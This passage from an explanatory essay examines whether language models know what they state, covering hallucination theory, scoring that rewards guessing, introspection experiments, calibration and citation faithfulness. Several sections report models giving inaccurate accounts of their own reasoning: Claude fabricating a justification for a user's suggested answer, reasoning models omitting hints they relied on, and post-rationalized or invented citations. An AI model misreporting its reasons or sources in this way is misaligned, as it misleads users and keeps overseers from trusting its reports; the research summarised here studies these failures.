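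0.2 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 − 0 ≈ 0.18.

A perfectly calibrated base model would get at least 18 per cent of birthdays wrong, even if every sentence in its training text were true. The bound gives no reason to expect mistakes about capital cities, which appear often in the text.

Good calibration can lead to falsehoods because δ concerns how well the model's probabilities match the text it learned from, not how well its confidence matches its accuracy. A chatbot that replied "I don't know" wherever ordinary text would give a date would make fewer mistakes but imitate ordinary text badly.

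The theorem therefore doesn't show that chatbots have to make things up. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never state a falsehood. The theorem also doesn't explain some of the best-known mistakes. Models have often invented books and articles, even though authors publicise their work and most titles appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues attribute such errors to neural networks storing titles less reliably than databases do.

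A more philosophical objection is that the theory doesn't define truth. *Innovation* (2026) observes that in an earlier version, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a fact is a statement that can occur in the kind of document the model learned from. A model trained on Wikipedia would then "hallucinate" whenever it wrote something that isn't in Wikipedia, even if it was true. The later version avoids this by starting from a set of errors and assuming that the training text contains none of them. It still doesn't define truth, but it doesn't need to in order to set a lower bound on mistakes.

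### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training is supposed to remove such errors, and it removes many. Kalai and colleagues think the rest survive partly because of how developers score their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

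Their remedy is to penalise errors and to include the penalty in the question. If a model should answer only when its chance p of being right is greater than t, a wrong answer should cost t/(1 − t) points. For a threshold of 75 per cent, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. The expected score for answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 3 = 4p − 3

which is above zero only if p is greater than 0.75. A model with an 80 per cent chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one with a 60 per cent chance loses 0.6. "I don't know" scores 0. (The 2025 preprint gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

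They tried this on four models in the version they published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). The test was SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions about obscure facts. When the prompt didn't mention penalties, the published scores imply roughly these results:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% |
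| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% |

Grok 4 is well ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 under the usual scoring method. If each wrong answer loses a point, Claude is slightly ahead, averaging 0.07 points per question against Grok's 0.02. The researchers used each model's default settings and didn't intend a controlled comparison, but the example shows how much the ranking depends on whether wrong answers are penalized.

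They also had each model answer every question twice and abstain if it judged the two answers inconsistent. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44 to 14 per cent, while its right answers fell only from 49 to 42 per cent. Comparing repeated answers therefore revealed a good deal about which were wrong, but GPT-5 made little use of this information in its ordinary replies.

Stating the penalty in the prompt helped, but not enough. With a penalty of one point, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models' stated confidence stayed nearly the same as the penalty rose. That is reasonable, since a higher penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be true and should change only whether the model gives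 it.

These results support the claim that ordinary scoring rewards guessing, but they are weaker evidence that scoring is why models guess. Claude Opus 4.5 declined to answer a third of the questions although its developer competes on the same tests as other developers, so developers evidently have some freedom. And if a model guessed only because wrong answers carried no penalty, it should have stopped when the prompt specified one. A model that kept guessing may have learned the habit in training, or may not have estimated its chances of being right well enough. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge a practical limit to the remedy, since people rarely state a penalty when they ask a chatbot something.

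### Familiar and unfamiliar names

A model can decline questions sensibly only if its internal activity differs between those it can answer and those it can't. In 2024 Javier Ferrando and colleagues found such a difference in Google's Gemma 2 models. Some features were active when the model processed the name of a film, city, song or sports player it could recall facts about, and other features were active when it couldn't recall any. Strengthening the "unknown" features made the model decline questions about well-known names, while strengthening the "known" features made it invent facts about names it would otherwise have said it didn't recognise.

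Jack Lindsey and colleagues found something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in the same study as their Dallas and Austin work. Features that lead the model to decline are active by default when someone asks it a question. When the question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for familiar names suppress them and the model answers. They stay active if the question is about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers made up. When the researchers turned on the features for a known answer, the model claimed that Batkin played chess.

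This mechanism may also explain some confident mistakes. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known computer scientist, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. His name was probably familiar enough to turn off the default, although the model couldn't recall a paper of his. Familiarity with a name suggests that one knows something about the person, but not necessarily the fact in question. Psychologists have found that people, too, often judge how well they remember something by how familiar it seems rather than by what they can retrieve.

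These findings fit reliabilism well, because the signal makes the model's answers more reliable by suppressing some of the bad ones. It is less clear whether they mean the model knows what it knows. A smoke alarm detects smoke without knowing anything about its own sensor. The familiarity features affect whether the model answers, but the experiments don't show that the model represents them as being about its own memory.

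### What would count as introspection

Philosophers call it introspection when someone reports what she is thinking by attending to her own mind. Models produce similar reports, but they have also learned from many human reports. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a modest test. A model's report about itself is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism that helped cause the report in the right way.

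In Comșa and Shanahan's first example, Gemini 1.5 wrote a poem about elephants and then described its writing process. The description included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model can't have done. They conclude that it was imitating what poets say about their work. A model's account of its reasons can misdescribe its computation in the same way.

Their second example is the temperature setting, which controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. Gemini can't read this setting, but it can estimate it from what it has written, because a low temperature makes its text more predictable. Comșa and Shanahan count a correct estimate as a minimal case of introspection, because the setting affects the text and the text affects the estimate. It is an odd case, though, because another model could read the same text and do just as well. A woman who notices typing errors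 in her own email and infers that she must be tired has learned something about herself, but most people wouldn't call that introspection.

Lindsey's experiments in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) are better in this respect, because they changed something that wasn't in the text. He added the activations for a concept to a Claude model while it was working, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought and what the thought was about. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested, did best, but even under the best conditions Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept only about a fifth of the time. He concluded that current models have a limited kind of introspective awareness and that it usually fails.

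*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for a stricter kind of introspection. The model's report must depend on its internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the input alone. The model must also represent something about its own states, not merely be in them. For example, a model that classifies a film review as hostile uses its internal states but doesn't report on them.

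A later study re-examined an experiment on whether models can tell how strongly they hold a fact. In the original experiment, researchers gave models texts that contradicted a fact the models had learned, such as that Paris is the capital of France. They used the models' activations to measure whether the text or the learned fact had more influence, sorted the results into three classes, and had the models predict the class from examples. Llama 3 was right 46 per cent of the time. But a simple classifier did at least as well, at 50 per cent, using only the initial embeddings of two words, such as "France" and "Rome". The models could therefore have succeeded without any access to their own later states.

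Singh and colleagues added a condition to Lindsey's experiment in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept but nobody altered its activations. Four models with public weights often reported an injection in these cases too, even when told to distinguish an injection from the prompt's influence. They seemed to detect that something was unusual, but not that someone had interfered. Singh and colleagues couldn't test Claude, so their result doesn't show that Lindsey's models made the same mistake, only that the original design couldn't rule it out.

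A model may not need introspection to know what it knows. Some philosophers think that people usually find out whether they believe something by considering the subject of the belief rather than by examining their own minds. For example, a woman who is asked whether she believes it will rain looks at the sky. A model could similarly check whether it knows a date by generating the date several times and comparing the results. This method would not obviously satisfy either of Singh and colleagues' conditions, but it would still let the model warn a user that an answer is a guess.

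### Whether calibration justifies an answer

For a reliabilist, an answer is justified if a reliable process produced it, and calibration is only evidence about that reliability. If the answers a model gives with 95 per cent confidence are right 95 per cent of the time, they come from a fairly reliable process, and the true ones are good candidates for knowledge. The answers it gives with 50 per cent confidence may be equally well calibrated, but they come from an unreliable process. A calibrated model's confidence therefore helps an observer to tell the reliable answers from the unreliable ones.

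Bayesian epistemologists give calibration a larger role. They hold that belief comes in degrees, which should follow the rules of probability and change with the evidence. Evidence E supports a hypothesis H when P(H | E) > P(H), counts against it when P(H | E) < P(H), and is irrelevant when the two are equal. Some Bayesians also require a person's degrees of belief to match actual frequencies, so they consider calibration part of what makes a set of beliefs rational.

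Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested whether the confidence of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both now old, changed in this way. GPT-4o's results on 200 science questions were as follows:

| Text supplied with the question | Average confidence | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 73% |
| Accurate supporting text | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| The same text plus sentences contradicting half of it | 97.7% | 90.5% |
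| Only conflicting text | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| Text about a different question | 86.1% | 70% |

Supporting evidence raised GPT-4o's confidence and conflicting evidence lowered it, as they should. But contradictions mixed into the supporting text made almost no difference, and irrelevant text lowered its confidence by more than six points when it should have had no effect. GPT-3.5 did worse. On arithmetic problems, conflicting text raised its confidence from 74 to 93 per cent, while its accuracy fell from 8 to 2 per cent.

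Kim and colleagues conclude that these models don't have justified beliefs in the Bayesian sense, while noting that this isn't the only theory of knowledge. A problem with this inference is that they averaged a model's confidence in whatever answer it gave, and that answer could change with the evidence. If GPT-3.5 adopted a false answer from a misleading text, it was reasonable for it to be more confident in that answer than in its earlier guess. The results with irrelevant text are better evidence of a failure, though people also get distracted, and Kim and colleagues didn't test people for comparison.

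An internalist will ask whether a model's confidence gives it a reason to believe its answer. If Norman's hunches about the president felt stronger when they were right, he would be well calibrated, but BonJour could still object that he has no reason to trust the feeling. He would have a reason if he kept a record and saw that his strong hunches were nearly always correct. A language model usually has no such record, but a developer could put one in its context. If the model read there that 82 per cent of the answers it gave with 98 per cent confidence were right, it would have a reason to give a lower figure next time.

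## Whether citations and stated reasons supply justification

A model with that record in its context might ignore it and go on stating 98 per cent, even though the record is a good reason to give a lower figure. People do this too. Suppose a juror hears conclusive DNA evidence that a man committed a burglary, but it is his tattoos that convince her. When another juror asks why she thinks he is guilty, she mentions the DNA. Her belief is true and she cites excellent evidence for it, but she would believe the same if the laboratory had found nothing.

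The juror doesn't base her belief on the reason she gives. Philosophers generally think that a belief must be based on a reason to be justified, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, so having good evidence isn't enough. Korcz (1997), in *Recent Work On The Basing Relation*, would call her belief merely justifiable, because she has reasons that could justify it but hasn't based it on them.

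Philosophers disagree about what this connection is. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) describes four accounts, which differ on what the juror's belief is based on. If a reason has to cause the belief, hers is based on the tattoos. It is also based on the tattoos if basing means that she would tend to give up the belief on losing the reason, since she would still think the man guilty if the laboratory withdrew its report. But her belief is based on the DNA if the reason only has to seem good to her, or if basing depends on what she would say in defence of the belief.

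Under the last account, a chatbot's answers would very easily count as based on the sources it cites, because citing a source is a way of defending an answer. The causal account and the one about giving up the belief are more useful, because researchers can change a source or an internal state and see whether the answer changes.

A causal link isn't enough for basing, though. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the capital of Uganda, and a page in its context says the capital is Kampala. If the chatbot answers "Kampala" just because no other city appears on the page, the page caused the answer and supports it. But the chatbot would have given the same answer if the page had said that Kampala was not the capital. To be based on the page, the answer has to depend on what the page says about the city.

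### Whether the source exists

Early chatbots invented many of their references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics, then checked all 636 references by hand. GPT-3.5 had made up 55 per cent of its references and GPT-4 18 per cent. The invented references often combined a real author's name with a fictitious title, which made them harder to spot.

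Most chatbots can now search the web, but some of the links they give still don't work. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested links from ten systems. They counted a link as invented if it didn't work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no record of it. By this measure, the systems invented between 3 and 13 per cent of their links. The archive doesn't save every page, so a few of these links may once have worked.

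Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research mode, which writes long reports averaging 113 links each, had the highest rate. About 10 per cent of the links from OpenAI's deep research mode were dead, but only 3.5 per cent seemed to be invented. The other dead links were to real pages that had gone offline. This difference matters for basing, because an answer can be based on a page that has since disappeared but not on one that never existed.

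Invented links are fairly easy to prevent. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for checking their own links, the share of dead links fell below 1 per cent for all three, including a drop from 16 to 0.6 per cent for GPT-5.1. The tool couldn't classify 10 to 20 per cent of links, often because a website blocked it, but most of those worked in an ordinary browser. A small model with the same tool did much worse because it kept proposing links that the tool had already rejected.

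### Whether the source supports the claim

A working link may lead to a page that doesn't support the answer. Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and others built SourceCheckup to test for this in answers to medical questions. It splits a chatbot's reply into separate statements, downloads the cited pages, and has a language model judge whether they support each statement. Their 2024 preprint, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, reports that GPT-4's judgements agreed with doctors' 88 per cent of the time.

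In the published version of *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used their framework to test seven models on 800 questions. Depending on the model, the cited sources failed to fully support between 50 and 90 per cent of replies. For GPT-4o with web search, they failed to support about 30 per cent of individual statements and nearly half of whole replies. Figures for whole replies can make the citations look worse than they are, because one unsupported statement is enough for a reply to fail. If each statement had an independent 90 per cent chance of being supported, only about 59 per cent of replies with five statements would pass (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

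Public broadcasters found similar problems with news. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union produced with the BBC, journalists from 22 organisations in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 replies from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found that 45 per cent of replies had at least one significant issue, meaning one that could materially mislead a reader, and 31 per cent had a significant problem with sourcing. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72 per cent of its replies, and each of the others in fewer than 25 per cent.

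The 31 per cent figure covers more than unsupported claims. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), from the same organisations, also lists missing, outdated and partisan sources among the ways sourcing can fail. An earlier BBC study had found significant issues in 51 per cent of replies about BBC news. The comparable figure fell to 37 per cent in the later study, according to ASIS International, though the assistants have all changed since.

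Some of the toolkit's examples also provide evidence about basing. ChatGPT told one evaluator that Francis was the current pope, and cited a source that correctly said Francis had died and Leo XIV had succeeded him. The answer evidently wasn't based on that part of the source. In another reply, Perplexity said that according to a Georgian broadcaster's website, Elon Musk had not made a Nazi salute. It had found nothing about the salute on the site and treated this as a denial. This answer may well have been based on the lack of coverage, but the lack of coverage didn't support it.

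### Whether the source produced the answer

A model may answer from its weights that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cite a page that says so. The page supports the claim, but if the model would have answered "Berlin" without it, the answer is not based on the page. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They define a citation as faithful if the document was in the model's context, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it.

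They tested this with Command R+, which Cohere had trained to answer from documents. After the model had answered a question and cited its sources, the researchers copied a few words from the answer into another document and asked again. A phrase such as "Emperor penguin" at the end of an unrelated document shouldn't make it a source. When the model repeated its original statement, it cited the altered document 12 per cent of the time if the researchers had chosen the document at random, and 57 per cent of the time if they had chosen a relevant one that the model hadn't cited before.

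In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5, with 7 billion weights. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary instead.

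The researchers also checked how often the model cited each passage without the added words. This mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for another statement. Because the researchers had selected these passages for that reason, the model's citation rate for them without the added words was 100 per cent. With the added words, it cited them somewhere in its answer 79 to 90 per cent of the time, so the addition did not raise the rate.

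The added words led the model to cite relevant passages it hadn't cited before in 14 or 15 per cent of cases on two sets of questions, 9 per cent on another and 3 per cent on the last. These rates are far below 57 per cent, though the model and the way of counting were different. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other developers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. Two did about as well as the original and one did slightly worse, so learning to answer correctly hadn't taught them to cite faithfully.

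These tests show that a few matching words can lead a model to cite a passage, which is a good reason to distrust citations as reports of where an answer came from. But the tests don't show that the answer came from the model's weights. The Qwen model could have used the article about Ledger both times and changed only which passage it cited.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause of citations inside Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion weights. They asked it questions such as what the capital of Uganda is, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied activations from one run into the other to find out which of them made the model start a citation.

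An important early step in citing was matching names between the question and the document. When the document mentioned Uganda, the model's activations for "Uganda" in the question changed, and copying these activations between runs could restore or prevent the citation. The activations for the answer weren't among the most decisive. When van Dort and Heuss amplified the parts of the network that promoted citation by 20 per cent, the model supplied more than 90 per cent of the citations it had previously left out, with almost no effect on whether its answers were right. So citing seems to be partly separate from producing the answer. The study tested one small model on simple questions, and larger models may cite differently.

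### Tracing an answer to training data

When a model answers from its weights, its answer depends on documents it learned from. Researchers can sometimes search for those documents without relying on the model's statements about them.

The simplest method is to search the training text for the answer's words. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, finds long passages of a reply that appear word for word in the training text of its OLMo models. A match shows that the model could have learned the words there, but it doesn't show that the model would have answered differently without that document. The method also requires access to the training text, which most companies keep secret.

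Influence functions come closer to measuring dependence. They estimate how the probability of an answer would have changed if a particular document had counted for more in training:

influence ≈ ∇log p(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇log p(document)

Each ∇ is a list of numbers showing how a small change in each weight would affect the probability of the answer or the document. If changes that make the document more likely also make the answer more likely, the influence is positive. H measures how much changing the weights would worsen the model's fit to the rest of the training data, so H⁻¹ gives less weight to changes that would worsen that fit more. In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic used an approximation of this method on models with up to 52 billion weights.

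The training documents that most influence a model's answer are often not ones a person would cite. In 2024 Tyler Chang and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that the passages that most affected a model's answer to a factual question often didn't state the fact. Laura Ruis and colleagues found that for simple mathematical problems, the influential documents tended to show how to solve similar problems and seldom contained the answer.

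A trace can therefore reveal more about what caused an answer than the model's own citation does. If it showed that a medical answer depended mainly on textbooks and not on a joke website, a user would have some reason to trust the answer. But the cause of a belief isn't always the believer's reason for it. In Kurt Sylvan's *Epistemic Reasons II*, a brain lesion makes groundless beliefs pop into Jessie's head. The lesion explains why she has them, but she has no reasons of her own for them. Textbooks, unlike lesions, usually lead to true beliefs. A reliabilist will consider that enough for justification, but some internalists will think the model is no better off than Jessie.

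### Stated reasons

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is how schools teach addition, and it is a good reason to believe the total is 95. But the model had combined a rough estimate with a separate calculation of the last digit, and its explanation probably reflects the many explanations of addition in its training text.

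The false explanation doesn't make the answer unjustified. If the model's actual method reliably gives correct totals, a reliabilist can count the answer as knowledge, although the explanation isn't evidence that the method is reliable. Claude may also have taken the question as a request to explain how addition works, as a person might if asked how she knew that 7 plus 5 is 12.

In a more troubling example from the same study, the researchers asked Claude to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5 and round down, and mentioned that they had got 4 by hand. Claude wrote that the cosine was about 0.8 and that 5 times 0.8 was 4. But its activations showed that it had divided the suggested answer by 5 to get the 0.8, which it then presented as a reason for that answer.

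In 2025 Yanda Chen and others at Anthropic tested how often this happens in reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When a hint led a model to change its answer to the suggested one, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Claude's reasoning was usually longer when it left out the hint, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

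Written reasoning does sometimes affect a model's answer. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. The final answer often changed on some tasks and hardly ever on others. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated the hint experiment with hints that were hard to work out. The models nearly always wrote down the steps, presumably because they couldn't use the hint without them. So a model's stated reasons are more likely to be its real ones when the problem is too hard to solve without writing out the steps. A short justification of an easy answer is much weaker evidence of how the model reached it.

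People also give false reasons sincerely. In the 1970s Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Forty per cent chose the pair on the far right and 12 per cent the pair on the far left. The shoppers explained their choices by the quality of the stockings, and nobody mentioned position. When the researchers asked whether position might have affected the choice, nearly everyone denied it.

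So it would be unfair to conclude from the hint experiments alone that models never have reasons for what they say. But the addition example shows a larger gap in self-knowledge than the stockings example. A person who adds 36 and 59 on paper usually knows whether she carried a 1, even if she can't say why she likes a pair of stockings. Claude described a whole procedure that it hadn't followed. If it had first written out the steps of the sum, it could have based its explanation on them.

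### Beliefs ascribed to other people

A chatbot also attributes beliefs and knowledge to people. If it writes that an economist believes prices will fall, that can be true even if prices rise. But if it writes that the economist knows prices will fall, it implies that they will, because nobody can know something false. Someone who confuses the two may treat an opinion as established fact.

Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, used 13,000 questions to test whether models make this distinction. In one task, a user states a belief and asks whether she holds it. If she writes that she believes Sydney is the capital of Australia, the right answer is yes, even though the capital is Canberra. Models often answered no, or that they couldn't tell. The researchers also concluded that models lacked a robust grasp that knowledge requires truth.

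A version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* covered 24 models. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) reports that models released from May 2024 onwards were on average 34.3 per cent less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, compared with 38.6 per cent for older models. When the belief belonged to someone else, such as Mary, the difference for the newer models was only 1.6 per cent. This suggests that they could distinguish belief from truth but tended to correct the person they were talking to.

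Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, found more evidence for this explanation. They tested ten models with public weights on 18 ways of expressing a belief. With "I believe", the models did 28 percentage points worse on false claims than on true ones. The gap grew to 50 points with "I vaguely remember" and reversed with "I seriously doubt". In a sample of the models' written reasoning, the models got 25 per cent of the questions about false beliefs right when they checked whether the claim was true, compared with 76 per cent when they did not.

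Telling the models not to check the facts raised their accuracy on false beliefs expressed with phrases such as "I believe" and "I think" from 48 to 81 per cent, while telling them to check lowered it to 37 per cent. Nguyen and Salim conclude that the models can do the task but confuse it with another task. They are probably right, but the correct answer to every question was yes, so an instruction that only made the models more agreeable would also have raised their scores. Nguyen and Salim didn't test the strongest commercial models, which may do better.

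These mistakes matter to anyone who relies on a chatbot's account of what someone thinks. A therapist who uses one to summarise a session, for example, needs to know what her patient believes, even if the belief is false. But they don't show that models know nothing, since a small child can know where her shoes are before she understands that other people can have false beliefs.

### Forgotten evidence

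People know many things without remembering where they learned them. Alvin Goldman described Sally, who once read about the health benefits of broccoli in the science section of a good newspaper. She has forgotten the article and can't think of any other evidence, but still believes that broccoli is healthy. Goldman thought her belief was justified and counted as knowledge. So a model's inability to say where it learned something doesn't by itself show that it lacks knowledge.

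Goldman also imagined a case in which Sally read the claim in a disreputable tabloid and then forgot where. Her belief would seem the same to her, but he thought it would be unjustified. If he is right, whether a model's answer is justified depends partly on the quality of the documents it came from, even if neither the model nor the user can identify them. This is more reassuring for well-known facts than for a claim that appeared on only one anonymous web page.

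Another difference is that Sally trusted the newspaper when she read it, and presumably wouldn't have believed the same claim on a packet of broccoli. Training adjusts a model's weights to predict reliable and unreliable text alike, but the model may learn to treat them differently. In 2023 Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained models on text in which one random string of characters marked useful definitions and another marked misleading ones. When they then trained the models on new definitions, the models made more use of those with the first mark. This tendency would help a model learn more from encyclopedias than from joke websites, though it isn't the same as deciding to trust a newspaper. But children also accept a great deal from their parents before they can judge whether to trust them.

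Internalists can also reply to Goldman that Sally still has a reason for her belief, since she knows that most of what she remembers about food came from decent sources. A model could have a similar reason if its context included a record of its accuracy.

None of this excuses an invented citation. If Sally names *The Lancet* as the source of her belief about broccoli because it sounds like a plausible source, her belief is no less justified than before, but her statement about its source is false. A friend who trusts the claim because of *The Lancet* is misled about how good the evidence is.

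### When an attribution is part of the justification

A citation identifies what justifies an answer only if the answer depends on what the source says. Developers can build this dependence into a system. In 2024 Aviv Slobodkin and colleagues described one that first selects passages from the documents and then writes each sentence from those passages. The sentence may still misstate its source, and the model may still draw on its weights.

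Other systems do the reverse, writing an answer and then searching for something to cite. Wallat and colleagues describe them as unfaithful by design. This is fair if the system keeps its answer whatever it finds. But a person who recalls a date and then looks it up has a new reason to believe it, as long as she would have changed her mind if the book had disagreed. A system that withdrew any statement it couldn't find a page to support would be in a similar position. The source wouldn't explain how the system arrived at the answer, but it would partly explain why the system kept it. For a reliabilist, such a check could justify the answer by making the process more reliable.

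Researchers could test for this by changing the cited page. If a chatbot says a museum closes on Tuesdays and cites the museum's website, they could replace "Tuesday" with "Wednesday" on a copy of the page and ask again. A chatbot that changed its answer would be relying on the page. One that repeated "Tuesday" and still cited the page would be like the juror. A chatbot that kept its answer but pointed out that the page disagreed might have good reasons from elsewhere, and at least its citation wouldn't mislead anyone.

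A checkable source is useful even if the chatbot didn't use it to produce the answer. A user who reads on a museum's website that it closes on Tuesdays can base her belief on the website. Her justification then doesn't depend on whether the chatbot read the page, remembered the closing day or guessed it. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, a study of doctors in the United States and the Netherlands, one doctor said he used Perplexity because it gave sources he could check.

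To check a citation, a user has to read the source and know enough to judge it. *When fluency outpaces provenance* separates whether a source exists and supports the claim from whether it is adequate for the user's purpose. A study of healthy adults might support a statement about a drug's safety but be no use to a pregnant woman. The user may also lack the time or training to tell whether a source is adequate.

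Experts don't always check citations either. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) documents 100 invented references in papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, even though three to five researchers had reviewed each paper. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) recommends that research agents link each important claim to the specific evidence for it, so that checking takes less work. People can check the museum's closing day in a few seconds if the link goes to the sentence on its website that states it, but most will never open a link to a 300-page annual report.
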